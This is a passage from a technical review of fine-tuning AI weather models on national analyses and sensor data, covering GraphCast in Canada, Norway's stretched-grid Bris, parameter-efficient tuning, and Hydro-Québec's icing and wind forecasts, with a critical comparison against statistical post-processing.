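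Something similar may have happened when ECMWF changed its formula for mountain drag and large-scale forecasts at first got worse. Van Niekerk, Sützl and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian optimisation of parameters in the ECMWF IFS*, retuned five drag parameters with a partly automatic search. This restored forecasts higher in the atmosphere to at least their former quality and significantly improved those near the ground. But the search judges each set of parameters by a combined score, and the ECMWF memorandum warns that compensating errors can let gains in some regions mask losses in others.

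Tuning how plants and soil release water cannot fully replace a source of water that the model lacks. The IFS does not represent irrigation in India and South-East Asia, and Arduini and colleagues think this is the likely reason that short-range humidity forecasts there became less accurate with the monthly maps. They also think developers can use large or persistent adjustments on the maps to find where the physics needs work.

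Others see the ability to absorb faults as an advantage. *Can ensemble‐based parameter estimation aid parameterization design?* suggests deliberately using adjustable parameters to compensate for errors in a formula's structure. Zängl accepts that ICON's tuning may do this to some extent and that the two kinds of correction are hard to separate. In DWD's experience, however, better physics still improves the forecasts, and the tuning adapts to new formulas within a couple of days. ECMWF's fixed maps cannot adapt by themselves. Farchi and colleagues expect their network to need only some further training after an upgrade, but they have not yet tested this.

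Changing the model also takes more testing than correcting its output. A forecaster can check a station correction against that station's records without running the weather model. Anyone who changes the model has to run it again and examine every region, season and variable that the change might affect. To save computing time in the 2025 test, Farchi and colleagues ran a ten-day forecast only every second day, on a grid about three times coarser than the operational one. Such an effort can be worthwhile for a bias across the whole tropics, but for one cold valley, fitting a constant to local readings takes far less work.

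## Fine-tuning AI models on national weather analyses in Canada and Norway

Most published AI weather models were trained on ERA5, which arrives several days late. A weather service that adopts one therefore has to start its forecasts from its own analysis, which differs systematically from ERA5. When Canada's weather service started Google's GraphCast from its own analyses, the model's one-day forecast of temperature about 1.5 km up had an error of 1.35 K, more than twice the 0.64 K error it has when started from ERA5.

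Fine-tuning can remove most of that loss. Canada fine-tuned GraphCast on its own analysis and kept the same grid, while Norway also added a much finer grid over the Nordic countries.

### How fine-tuning works

Training changes each weight in a network by a small step:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

The gradient measures how fast the forecast error rises as the weight increases. If raising a weight by 0.01 raises the error by 0.02, the gradient is 2. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.800 then becomes 0.798. The program repeats this for every weight after each small batch of cases (most programs also adjust the step according to recent gradients). Fine-tuning uses the same rule as the original training and usually goes like this:

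1. Load the trained weights, instead of starting from random numbers.
2. Collect new training cases. GraphCast takes two analyses six hours apart as input, and the target is the analysis six hours later.
3. Train on single six-hour forecasts at a low learning rate.
4. Feed the forecasts back into the network to make longer ones. The program averages the error over all the steps and changes the weights to reduce that average.
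5. Test the result on later dates that played no part in training.

The learning rate is low because the weights already hold what the network learned from decades of weather, and large steps can destroy this before the new data replace it. If the rate is too low, though, the network hardly adapts. Subich (2025), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning of 37-Level GraphCast with the Canadian Global Deterministic Analysis*, chose the rate for most stages by testing each candidate on a few hundred training cases and keeping the one with the lowest error on 64 separate forecasts.

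Longer forecasts need their own training because, from the third step on, GraphCast works entirely from its own output, and small errors can grow. When Subich trained the network on 12-hour forecasts, the error measure fell by only 0.5 per cent at 12 hours but by 5 per cent at 72 hours.

### Why squared error smooths the fields

GraphCast's training minimises the squared error, which favours vague forecasts when the position of a feature is uncertain. Suppose a narrow band of rain will bring 10 mm to one of two neighbouring towns and leave the other dry, with equal chances. A forecast of 10 mm for one town and none for the other is perfect half the time and wrong by 10 mm at both towns the other half, so its mean squared error averages 50. A forecast of 5 mm for both towns is always wrong by 5 mm at each, so its mean squared error is only 25. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because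 a sharp forecast in the wrong place is penalised once for the false rain and again for the missed rain.

The positions of weather features become less certain with lead time, so training on longer forecasts pushes the model further towards smooth output. Because the same weights produce every step, changes that lower the error on day three can also blur the forecast for day one.

Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling*, show the effect by splitting the weather map into waves of different lengths. For waves of one length, let Γ (gamma) be their amplitude in the forecast divided by their amplitude in the analysis, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the two. The squared error is then proportional to

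(1 − Γ)² + 2Γ(1 − ρ),

which is smallest when Γ = ρ. If the correlation has fallen to 0.5, waves at full strength score 1.0 and waves at half strength score 0.75. Short waves lose their predictability first, so the network suppresses small features such as rain bands and keeps the large-scale pattern.

The fix replaces Γ in the second term with the larger of 1 and Γ². Half-strength waves now score 1.25 and full-strength waves still score 1.0, so weakening the waves no longer lowers the score.

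### GraphCast on Canadian analyses

Subich used the full version of GraphCast, with 37 atmospheric levels, a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree (about 28 km) and 37 million weights. The model was originally trained on ERA5 data from 1979–2017. Canada's analysis system changed substantially in July 2019 and again in December 2021, leaving 29 months of consistent data between those changes, or about 3,500 analyses. Subich kept 2022 for choosing settings and 2023 for the final test.

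The first difficulty was stratospheric humidity, which has a different average and varies far more in the Canadian analyses than in ERA5. GraphCast rescales every input by its long-term average and standard deviation, so Subich recalculated both from the Canadian data. But the existing weights had been trained with the old scaling, so the first stage of training needed a learning rate more than 300 times that of the next.

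Subich also changed how much each level counts in the training error. Google had weighted levels by their air pressure, which gave the highest level 0.0064 per cent of the total weight. The new weights reflect how strongly a small change at each level affects a forecast five days later.

The whole procedure took 224 hours on four graphics processors (GPUs), or about 37 GPU-days. Google's original training took four weeks on 32 of its own processors, roughly 24 times as much processor time, though the chips differ. The table shows how the root-mean-square error in the height of the 500-millibar pressure surface, measured against the Canadian analysis, changed as Subich trained on longer forecasts. This surface is about 5.5 km up, and its height is a standard measure of the large-scale flow.

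| Forecast | Total tuning time (hours) | Day 1 (m) | Day 5 (m) | Day 10 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's operational physical model | – | 5.9 | 37.1 | 87.6 |
| GraphCast, untuned | 0 | 8.5 | 38.7 | 81.1 |
| Tuned on 6-hour forecasts | 34 | 5.4 | 34.6 | 84.9 |
| Then on forecasts up to 1 day | 81 | 5.2 | 32.7 | 82.7 |
| Then on 2-day forecasts | 143 | 5.2 | 32.1 | 80.8 |
| Then on 3-day forecasts | 224 | 5.2 | 31.7 | 79.5 |

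On day 5 the fully tuned model's error was 18 per cent lower than untuned GraphCast's and 15 per cent lower than the physical model's. Tuning on six-hour forecasts produced almost all the improvement on day 1, while later tuning stages mattered more for day 5 and beyond.

Both comparisons make the tuned model look somewhat better than it is. Untuned GraphCast had learned to produce fields that resemble ERA5, so part of its error is the difference between the two analyses. The physical model keeps its storms at full strength, so it incurs the double penalty. Its ten-day error is even larger than the 85.6 m error from forecasting the seasonal average every day, although its forecasts contain realistic weather systems and the average contains none.

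The tuned model's forecasts were smooth. Five days ahead, its temperatures about 1.5 km up had only a quarter of the analysis's variance at wavelengths near 80 km, or half the amplitude. Smoothing increased most noticeably between the two-day and three-day stages. The last stage therefore reduced error slightly but lost detail, a poor tradeoff for anyone forecasting severe storms.

To help separate the effect of the Canadian analyses from that of recent data and extra training, Subich repeated the training schedule with ERA5 data for the same dates. Day-1 error fell by 9 per cent, day-5 error barely changed and day-10 error rose by 9 per cent. The day-5 gains in the table therefore come mainly from adapting to the Canadian analyses.

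The control run also overfitted. Its five-day forecasts improved most for the 29 months used in training, and only part of that improvement carried over to 2022 and 2023. This is surprising because the network has 37 million weights, far too few to memorise exactly even a single forecast step of about 235 million values. Subich suggests that smoothing makes overfitting easier, because a smooth map contains less detail to memorise.

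### Tuned versions of GraphCast in daily use

Google DeepMind had already released a 13-level GraphCast tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016–2021. The US agency NOAA trained that model further on its own analyses from March 2021 to September 2022. When given Canadian analyses as input, Google's tuned version had lower errors than the untuned 37-level model on days 1 and 5. Subich's model matched Google's tuned version after the first six-hour training stages.

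NOAA's fine-tuned GraphCast is now operational as the AIGFS. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, the first version started in December 2025 and used a training error calculated by wavelength to avoid the double penalty. This error and new weights for the levels made its hurricane intensity forecasts comparable to those of NOAA's physical model, the GFS. Shi, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Operational Verification Capability*, report that the AIGFS forecast the large-scale flow better than the GFS and had a smaller temperature bias over the contiguous United States. Version 1.1 replaced the first version on 27 July 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026).

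Fine-tuning is not always better than training from scratch. Frolov, Wang and colleagues, in *NOAA's Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*, compare an earlier fine-tuned GraphCast with one that NOAA trained from scratch on its own analyses. Both forecast the tracks of Atlantic storms better than the GFS but made the storms too weak. The version trained from scratch had the smaller intensity bias. The fine-tuned version may have retained some of what it learned from ERA5, whose grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core.

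Canada's current version of GraphCast, called GEML, was trained on ERA5, then on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016–2018 and finally on Canadian analyses for 2019–2023. The last period includes the 2021 upgrade, which came after Subich's training data ended. In May 2026 Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced that a hybrid system was operational. In this system, the physical model runs as usual but is gently pulled towards GEML's forecast. The pull acts only on patterns more than about 2,200 km across, where GEML is accurate and its smoothing hardly matters. The physical model computes the smaller features and the many variables that GEML lacks.

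Separovic and colleagues also tuned a sharper GEML with their modified error measure and used it to guide smaller features. Against weather balloon measurements, this hybrid's errors were 5–15 per cent lower than the physical model's on days 2 to 5. But it was up to 10 per cent worse than the hybrid with the smooth GEML after day 3 in winter and day 6 in summer. A smooth forecast is a better guide once details are unpredictable, so Canada intends to use the sharp version for short-range forecasts.

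### A fine grid over the Nordic countries

Norway's model, Bris, had to learn a stretched grid as well as a new analysis. Nipen, Haugen and colleagues built it on the design of ECMWF's AIFS, with points 2.5 km apart over the Nordic region and 31 km apart elsewhere (*Regional Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Global Stretched-Grid*, 2024). A single model can therefore forecast a storm as it moves from the Atlantic into the fine grid.

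The regional data came from MEPS, the physical ensemble that several Nordic and Baltic weather services run together. MEPS changed its grid in February 2020, so the researchers used only later analyses. A network trained from scratch on just two or three years of data predicted the large-scale weather poorly, so they first trained the model on 43 years of ERA5 and then added the fine grid. The table compares this model with its probabilistic successor.

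| | First Bris | Probabilistic Bris |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 43 years, at 100 km and then 31 km | 43 years, at 31 km |
| ECMWF operational analyses alone | none | 6 years |
| ECMWF analyses with MEPS at 2.5 km | 3.3 years | 5.2 years |
| Longest forecast in training | 24 hours | 36 hours |
| Error measure | Squared error | CRPS, at grid points and by wavelength |

The Nordic region covers 1.2 per cent of the Earth's surface, but the researchers gave it 33 per cent of the weight in the first model's training error. They then tested the model at Norwegian stations from June 2023 to May 2024. Its temperature forecasts gained about 24 hours of lead time on MEPS, so a two-day forecast was roughly as accurate as a one-day MEPS forecast. Its six-hour rainfall totals also had lower errors. Its wind forecasts were about as good as a single MEPS run but worse than the MEPS ensemble average, and its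 pressure forecasts were worse than MEPS beyond the first day.

Smoothing also affected this model, which predicted too few strong winds and too little heavy rain. Its daily minimum temperatures were too high and its maximums too low. Nipen and colleagues suggest correcting the distribution of wind speeds by post-processing, so a retrained model may still need correction.

*High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid* (Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) addresses the smoothing by training the model on the CRPS. The network receives random noise along with the weather data, so each run gives a different forecast, and an ensemble can have as many members as the user wants. In the example with the two towns, half the members can forecast 10 mm for one town and half can forecast 10 mm for the other, instead of all forecasting 5 mm for both.

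The CRPS at single grid points does not test whether neighbouring points fit together. EMOS has the same problem when it corrects places separately. A version of Bris trained only on this score produced rain fields full of small-scale noise. The researchers therefore added a second CRPS, calculated for the waves that make up the regional map. The fields then became much more coherent, and their wind variations at different wavelengths were close to those of MEPS.

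In 30-member ensembles compared at 254 Norwegian stations from April 2025 to March 2026, the CRPS of Bris was on average 13 per cent lower than that of MEPS for temperature and 10 per cent lower for pressure. For wind and rain the difference was less than 1 per cent. The Bris ensemble was too narrow, partly because every member starts from the same analysis. When Storm Dave struck southern Norway in April 2026, Bris located the strong winds well but underestimated their peak. It produces a forecast only for every sixth hour, and the strongest winds came between those hours.

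Apart from an adjustment for altitude, neither model's output was corrected for individual stations. EMOS would remove much of the local bias from both, and the 13 per cent lead for temperature could shrink, as the IFS's lead over the AIFS did in the 2025 wind test. Bris would still use far less energy. A three-day forecast for one member takes about 30 seconds and 5 watt-hours, while a MEPS member uses about 2,300 watt-hours. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute has run Bris four times a day for internal use since October 2025.

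### Errors that the analysis passes on

Bris's large gain in temperature accuracy is partly due to how MEPS handles station readings. MEPS uses the readings to correct its analysis, but much of the correction disappears within the first six hours of the forecast. If a station reads −8 °C where MEPS predicted −4 °C, the analysis may be −7 °C, and the forecast soon drifts back towards −4 °C. Bris learned to predict the next analysis, which includes new readings, so it learned to keep the forecast temperature low in such cases, which is in effect a kind of station correction.

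Nipen and colleagues scored the model at stations whose readings had gone into the analyses, and they warn that forecasts may improve less in places without such readings. Subich's study doesn't show whether this is true in Canada, because Subich scored forecasts only against analyses.

Bris also inherits the errors of its analyses, and even a 2.5 km grid cell can be much warmer than a frosty hollow inside it. A station correction can remove that difference, and so can training on station readings, which Hydro-Québec tried with its own sensors. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a model it is testing that makes forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis.

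### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can make a network worse at something it did well before, which researchers call forgetting. This happens because the program measures only the error on the new data. Suppose the old data fit best when one weight is 1.0, the new data fit best when it is 1.4, and the error is the square of the distance from the best value. At 1.2, the error is 0.04 on both, but fine-tuning keeps moving the weight to 1.4, where the error on the old data is 0.16.

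Subich's control run shows that forgetting can occur even when the data source stays the same. GraphCast had already learned to make good three-day forecasts from ERA5. When Subich trained it again on single six-hour steps of ERA5, the six-hour error eventually fell below its starting value, but the three-day error stayed higher than before. Subich had to train it on longer forecasts to restore the lost skill.

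In Norway, the learning rate determined how much the network forgot. Nordhagen and colleagues tried three rates when they added the fine grid:

- At 0.0001, forecasts of temperature, wind and rain were the worst of the three, because the network had not yet learned enough about the region. Pressure, which changes least between the coarse and fine data, was the exception.
- At 0.0002, the results were best overall.
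- At 0.0006, forecasts were good at first but worse at longer lead times, especially for rain.

The best learning rate was 20 times the rate used for ECMWF's operational analyses in the previous stage, but a fifth of the rate at the start of the ERA5 training. A low rate is therefore not always best, because the right value depends on how much the network still has to learn.

Lowering the weight of the Nordic region in the training error led to a similar trade-off, with better pressure forecasts but worse forecasts of temperature, wind and rain. The coarser AIFS ensemble also forecast pressure at the Norwegian stations better than Bris did, which fits the idea that Bris lost some large-scale skill in exchange for local detail. The two models differ in other ways, so something other than forgetting could explain the result.

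Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old data with the new, as ECMWF did when it adapted the AIFS to version 50r1. They also need to test for it outside the target region, because scores at Norwegian stations would not show that forecasts for Australia had become worse.

### Training only a few parameters

Another way to preserve what a network has learned is to keep most of its weights fixed. Subich proposes trying low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from language models, to keep forecasts sharp during training on long forecasts. LoRA freezes a table of weights and adds a correction made by multiplying two much thinner tables. If the weight table is 1,000 by 1,000, thin tables of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 reduce the numbers to train from a million to 16,000.

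Cao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models*, designed WeatherPEFT and tested it on Aurora, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The method gives the network extra inputs that describe the task, such as which variables it involves and how they relate. It also chooses which existing weights to train. It scores each weight by averaging its squared gradient over the training cases, which estimates how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the fit. Only the highest-scoring weights are updated at each step. Because early gradients are noisy, the method also adds a random number to each score and reduces this randomness as training proceeds.

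One test was to correct a ten-member ECMWF ensemble, which is a form of post-processing. Another was to convert global data from a coarse 5.6-degree grid to one four times finer. The table gives the errors for near-ground temperature. The parameter counts cover only the backbone.

| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | Ensemble correction, CRPS (K) | Finer grid, RMS error (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
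| Raw ensemble, or simple interpolation | 0 | 0.732 | 2.284 |
| Aurora's design, trained from scratch | 1,256 | 0.619 | 1.227 |
| LoRA | 3.6 | 0.637 | 1.190 |
| WeatherPEFT, small | 3.2 and 3.5 | 0.618 | 1.119 |
| WeatherPEFT, larger | 52 | 0.601 | 0.916 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1,240 | 0.604 | 0.906 |

For ensemble correction, WeatherPEFT came within about 2 per cent of full fine-tuning while training 3.18 million parameters, a quarter of one per cent of the number trained in full fine-tuning. On the finer-grid task, training a similar number of parameters gave an error 24 per cent higher than full fine-tuning, and it took 52 million to come close.

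Pretraining also helped little with the ensemble correction. Full fine-tuning of the pretrained Aurora gave a CRPS only 2 per cent lower than training the same design from random weights, whereas on the finer-grid task it gave an error 26 per cent lower. For the height of the 500-millibar surface, a much smaller network trained from scratch did slightly better than the fully tuned Aurora. Cao and colleagues suggest that correcting a probability forecast differs too much from what Aurora learned in pretraining. Training on how the atmosphere evolves may not help much with the particular errors of one ensemble.

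A small network trained only for post-processing may do nearly as well as a huge pretrained one. The test used ERA5 targets on a half-degree grid, so it does not show how either would do at a weather station.

### Finding out what fine-tuning changed

A forecaster can compare two MOS equations and see that the constant has changed from −3 to −1. Comparing a network's weights before and after fine-tuning gives millions of differences, which need not correspond to any change in the forecasts. In the example of the German station in a hollow, a node computed h = max(0, v − C) from cloud cover C, and the forecast was μ = T − 4h. If training changed these to h = max(0, 2v − 2C) and μ = T − 2h, three weights would differ but every forecast would be the same.

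Comparing the forecasts is more useful. Subich compared the errors of the tuned and untuned models level by level. The tuned model's errors were smaller at every height but varied with height in much the same way, which suggests it kept most of what GraphCast had learned from ERA5. The reduction was slightly larger in the stratosphere, where the Canadian humidity data had caused the most problems. Comparing the variance at different wavelengths revealed the smoothing, and saving the weights after each stage showed when it grew.

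These comparisons show where the forecasts changed but not always why. For example, the ERA5 control run had a smaller error at the highest level than untuned GraphCast. Subich thinks the new weights for the levels may be responsible, but checking this would require another run with the old weights. Similarly, WeatherPEFT's scores identify the model parameters that matter most for a task, but not what those parameters mean physically.

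One could measure how fine-tuning changed the forecasts for a single town by starting the tuned and untuned models from the same analyses and averaging the difference between their forecasts. If the tuned model is 2 °C colder on clear nights and no different on cloudy ones, that result describes the change as plainly as a regression coefficient would. But the same weights also produce the forecasts for every other town, and each town would need its own comparison.

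## Fine-tuning an AI model on Hydro-Québec's sensors

A weather service's analysis has one temperature for each grid cell, so a network cannot learn from analyses what a thermometer beside a particular power line will read. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public electricity company, needs forecasts for such places. In September 2025, Hydro-Québec and the Seattle company Silurian AI reported fine-tuning a weather model directly on sensor readings. They also gave four arguments that changing a model's weights is better than post-processing its forecasts.

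Silurian develops the model and has a commercial interest in the result. In an interview with Kertai (2025), *5 Q’s with Jayesh Gupta, CEO of Silurian*, Gupta described forecasts the company offers energy providers for risks such as flooding and icing.

### Maps and sensor readings from one network

The model, the Generative Forecasting Transformer (GFT), has 1.5 billion weights. According to Silurian's launch announcement, it forecasts up to 14 days ahead on a grid with a spacing of about 11 km. In the Quebec study, an encoder converts ECMWF's analysis into the network's internal state, and the backbone carries that state forward in time. A gridded decoder then produces weather maps and, in the same run, a point decoder produces forecasts for individual sites.

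Fine-tuning changed the backbone as well as the decoders. The developers trained the network on five quantities together.

| Quantity | Source of the readings |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 534 weather stations, hourly, without quality control |
| Precipitation | 241 of those stations, hourly, with automatic checks |
| Wind speed at turbine height | 65 masts near wind farms, with sensors 10 to 130 m up |
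| Ice on wind turbines | Lost electricity production at the wind farms |
| Rime ice on power lines | 14 icing stations on high ground near steep slopes |

For the first three quantities, the training loss measures the distance between forecast and reading. For ice, the network gives a probability p that ice forms, and a typical loss is cross-entropy, which equals −ln p if ice forms and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. When ice forms, the loss is 1.61 for a forecast of 20 per cent and 0.22 for one of 80 per cent. Every loss depends on the same backbone, so a mistake about ice can change weights that also affect the wind forecast.

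Each temperature station had the equivalent of at least five years of hourly readings, for a total of more than 23 million. That is many times the 1.6 million cases in Rasp and Lerch's German study, but GFT has more than 60 weights for every temperature reading. The network can learn from so little data only because it starts from weights that already forecast the weather well.

The developers trained the model on data from 2016–2023 and tested it on data from January 2024 to March 2025. They used the sensor readings only as training targets, so the model does not receive the latest readings when it makes a forecast. A MOS equation that includes those readings could do better in the first few hours, as ModelMIX did for German wind gusts.

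### The share of the gain that came from fine-tuning

For forecasts 6 to 72 hours ahead, the tuned model's mean absolute error was lower than that of ECMWF's raw forecasts by 15 per cent for temperature and wind and by 35 per cent for precipitation. These reductions include any advantage that GFT had over ECMWF's model before fine-tuning.

For precipitation, the gain from fine-tuning can be separated from the untuned model's advantage over ECMWF, because the tuned model's error was about 10 per cent lower than the untuned model's. If ECMWF's error is 100, the untuned GFT's is about 72 and the tuned model's is 65. GFT's error was therefore about 28 points lower than ECMWF's before fine-tuning, and training on the Quebec sensor data lowered it by about 7 more, a fifth of the total improvement.

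Even the 35 per cent may overstate how much better the rain forecasts were, because mean absolute error is a poor score for hourly rain. Suppose 1 mm falls in one hour out of ten. A forecast that puts the 1 mm in the wrong hour is wrong by 1 mm in two of the ten hours, so its average error is 0.2 mm. A forecast of no rain is wrong by 1 mm in only one hour, so its average error is 0.1 mm. A model can therefore halve its error by never forecasting rain. This favours a network that makes cautious forecasts over a physical model, which incurs this double penalty when it mistimes rain.

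For temperature, the tuned model had a lower error than ECMWF's at roughly a majority of stations in the first hours of the forecast and at 90 to 95 per cent of them on days 4 and 5. Correcting local biases alone would probably help most in the first hours, when those biases make up most of the error. GFT may forecast the large-scale weather better several days ahead. It may also give more cautious forecasts at that range, which lowers the average error, but a MOS regression does this too.

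The improvement over ECMWF had a similar geographic pattern before and after fine-tuning, but was larger afterwards. This again suggests that much of the advantage came from the base model. In the afternoon, the untuned model's temperature forecasts were at least as good as the fine-tuned model's.

The untuned model's errors in forecasting wind varied with the time of day, and fine-tuning reduced both this variation and the average error. The gain was largest in the evening and at night, when electricity demand and the risk of icing are highest. A much simpler method could have achieved part of this gain, since correcting each hour separately also removes biases that repeat every day.

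A 15 per cent improvement over raw temperature forecasts is within the usual range for post-processing. Neilley and Hanson's bias correction gained 7 per cent, and local EMOS in Germany gained 22 per cent. These studies used different scores and places, so their figures can't be used to estimate how EMOS would have done in Quebec. But since corrections also beat the raw forecast, an improvement over it doesn't prove that fine-tuning is better than a correction. Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a MOS or EMOS forecast for comparison.

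### Forecasting rime ice

Rime forms when cloud droplets colder than 0 °C hit a surface and freeze. Its weight can make power lines sag or break. Hydro-Québec measures rime with a probe that vibrates 40,000 times a second and slows down as ice builds up. When the frequency drops by 200 hertz, the station heats and shakes the probe until the ice comes off, and records one cycle.

The study scores ice forecasts by average precision. The forecasts are ranked from the highest probability to the lowest. For each forecast that was followed by ice, precision is the share of forecasts at that rank or higher that were followed by ice. Average precision is the mean of these values. If ice formed twice, after the forecasts ranked first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and their mean is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the frequency of ice.

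For rime within the next 24 hours, the tuned model scored 0.72. A physical index scored 0.53, and climatology, which uses only past frequencies, scored 0.37. The index multiplies the wind speed by the amount of liquid water in the cloud:

icing rate = wind speed × liquid water content.

It is zero unless the temperature is between about −13 and +2 °C and the cloud contains at least a minimum amount of water. For example, with a wind of 10 m/s and 0.2 g of water per cubic metre of air, 2 g of water pass through each square metre every second.

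The researchers calculated the index from ERA5 for the hours in question instead of from a forecast, which gave it an advantage. But ERA5's coarse grid smooths out the ridges where the sensors stand, and nobody fitted the index to the sensors' records, while the tuned model had eight years of training data from the sites. The tuned model's lead therefore shows that local ice readings are valuable, but not that using them requires changing the model's weights. A regression could have used the same readings to learn, for instance, that one ridge ices up at lower wind speeds than another.

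The result for wind turbines was less impressive. For forecasts exactly 24 hours ahead, average precision was 0.73 for the tuned model, 0.62 for climatology and 0.19 for the physical index. The target is also less certain, because the researchers inferred ice from lost electricity production, which can have other causes.

Average precision depends only on the ranking, so a model can score well even if all its probabilities are far too high. This matters when a utility decides whether to send out a crew. Let C be the cost of sending the crew, L the loss if ice forms and nobody acts, and α (alpha) the share of that loss the crew can prevent. With probability p of ice, the expected cost is C + p(1 − α)L with a crew and pL without one. Sending the crew pays if

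p ≥ C / (αL).

In the study's illustration, C is $50,000, L is $400,000 and α is 0.6, so the threshold is 20.8 per cent. The model gives a probability for each hour, and the study combines them into a probability for the day with

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₄).

This formula assumes that ice in one hour is independent of ice in the next, which is unrealistic. With an hourly probability of 1 per cent, it gives 21 per cent for the day, enough to send the crew. If ice usually lasts for many hours once it starts, the true daily probability is much closer to 1 per cent. A correction fitted to past 24-hour periods would fix this, so the tuned model may still need post-processing.

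The researchers estimate that, compared with decisions based on climatology, the forecasts would save 57 per cent as much as perfect forecasts would. The underlying costs are hard to interpret because the reported average cost with perfect forecasts, $39,055, is higher than the cost of never sending a crew. By their figures, ice formed in 8.7 per cent of cases, so never sending a crew would cost an average of 8.7 per cent of $400,000, or $34,800.

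### Four arguments for changing the weights

According to the study, fine-tuning makes forecasts of different variables more consistent, lets the model predict variables it originally lacked, allows one model to serve many sites, and improves forecasts of rare events.

Fine-tuning may keep the five quantities consistent with one another because the model computes them all from one internal state. If the backbone learns to recognise icy cloud on a ridge, the forecasts of temperature, wind and ice can all improve. But the losses compare each quantity only with its own readings, so they do not penalise impossible combinations. In Norway, Bris also had a shared backbone, but its rain fields were noisy until the developers added a loss for the whole map. The Quebec study had to treat 24 hourly ice probabilities as independent, which shows that the model's output lacks the links between hours.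 Ensemble copula coupling can restore such links after post-processing if the raw ensemble contains them. Comparing the energy scores of both approaches could test whether fine-tuning makes the forecasts more consistent.

MOS has predicted quantities missing from the weather model, such as thunderstorms, since the 1970s. The study's second claim, that post-processing cannot do this, is therefore wrong as stated. A developer could fit a similar equation to the rime probes' records, with forecast temperature, wind and cloud water as predictors. The study's own physical index also estimates icing from variables that do not include ice.

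A new decoder on a frozen backbone can also add variables. *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2025) left Aurora's weights unchanged and trained a decoder of about 300,000 weights for each new variable. For comparison, it retrained all 1.3 billion weights. The table gives results for six-hour forecasts in 2020.

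| Quantity | Mean absolute error, decoder | Mean absolute error, full tuning | Correlation, decoder | Correlation, full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential evaporation (mm) | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.958 | 0.992 |
| Runoff (mm) | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.420 | 0.559 |
| Soil moisture (m) | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.969 | 0.999 |

Full tuning was more accurate for all three, but the fully tuned model also received the current value of each new quantity as an input, and the decoders did not. Soil moisture changes little in six hours, so knowing its current value probably explains most of the difference. The decoders took half the training time and 35 per cent less memory. They worked best for quantities closely related to those Aurora was originally trained on, which may be a reason to retrain the backbone for something as different as ice on a wire.

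The third claim applies in part to MOS, which needed millions of equations. It applies less to newer methods, since Rasp and Lerch corrected forecasts for about 500 German stations with one small network. Rasp and colleagues argue more narrowly that building station forecasts into WeatherNext 3 saves processing time by removing the separate calibration step. That advantage is real, but a utility that fine-tunes GFT must retrain a network of 1.5 billion weights to learn from new sensors. With separate equations, it can add one site without affecting the others.

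Sharing weights can also make forecasts worse in some places. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) tuned another AI system on stations around the world. Compared with the original system, temperature errors fell over the contiguous United States but rose by up to 13 per cent on days 2 to 4 at about 30 Pacific stations. A few isolated stations have little influence on a loss averaged over thousands. The Quebec study divides its data by date, not by station, so it does not measure how well the tuned model would do at a site without sensors.

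The study's evidence on rare events consists of the ice scores and the results for winds above 25 m/s, at which turbines shut down. During hours of high icing risk, only the tuned model consistently showed any skill at forecasting such winds, while untuned GFT and ECMWF's forecasts had almost none. But a raw forecast can fail this test because it underestimates the wind at the mast. If the wind on a hilltop is usually 30 per cent stronger than forecast, a forecast of 20 m/s means 26 m/s at the turbine, and a simple correction would be enough to predict the shutdown.

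Post-processing can also make forecasts of rare events worse, as EMOS did for heat records, but fine-tuning on an average error has the same weakness. The 14 rime stations were tested over only one full winter and part of another, and a few long storms can produce many hours of ice at several stations at once.

### Tests of weight changes in other models

The study argues that fine-tuning gains more because it changes the model's internal dynamics instead of correcting the surface of its output. Aardvark Weather, an AI system that makes forecasts directly from observations, allows a closer look at this. Allen, Markou and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, built it from three networks:

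1. An encoder turns observations into a gridded analysis.
2. A processor advances the analysis one day at a time.
3. A decoder turns the gridded forecast into temperature or wind at a station.

The decoder in the preprint *Aardvark weather* (2024) was first trained on the processor's finished forecasts, which amounts to post-processing. All three networks were then trained together on station readings. The preprint reports that this last stage reduced the mean absolute error for temperature by 6 per cent globally and by 3 per cent over the contiguous United States. These figures are a better estimate of the gain from changing the weights than Quebec's 15 per cent, because the starting point already included a station correction. But the last stage also trained the decoder further, which may account for some of the gain.

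Almeida and colleagues made Aardvark's forecasts probabilistic and repeated the comparison. Training the whole system on stations lowered the CRPS by 2–10 per cent for temperature and 19–29 per cent for wind, compared with tuning its parts separately. The wind result is weaker evidence for changing the weights than it looks, because the original wind decoder's ensemble was too narrow, with only 32–41 per cent of the spread its errors required. Joint training raised this to 74–90 per cent.

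The effect of width alone can be estimated. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast has a standard deviation of s, the expected CRPS is

√[2(1 + s²)/π] − s/√π.

Raising s from 0.37 to 0.82 lowers this by 11 per cent, from 0.642 to 0.569. EMOS could have widened the forecasts without changing the model's weights. The rest of the gain came from a more accurate ensemble mean, whose error fell by 11–17 per cent, though retraining the decoder contributed to that too. For temperature, the spread was already nearly right, and widening it explains only about 1 per cent.

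Almeida and colleagues tuned separate copies of the system for temperature, wind and gridded forecasts. Each copy improved only on the target it was tuned for. This is some evidence that station forecasts can improve without a generally better model of the atmosphere.

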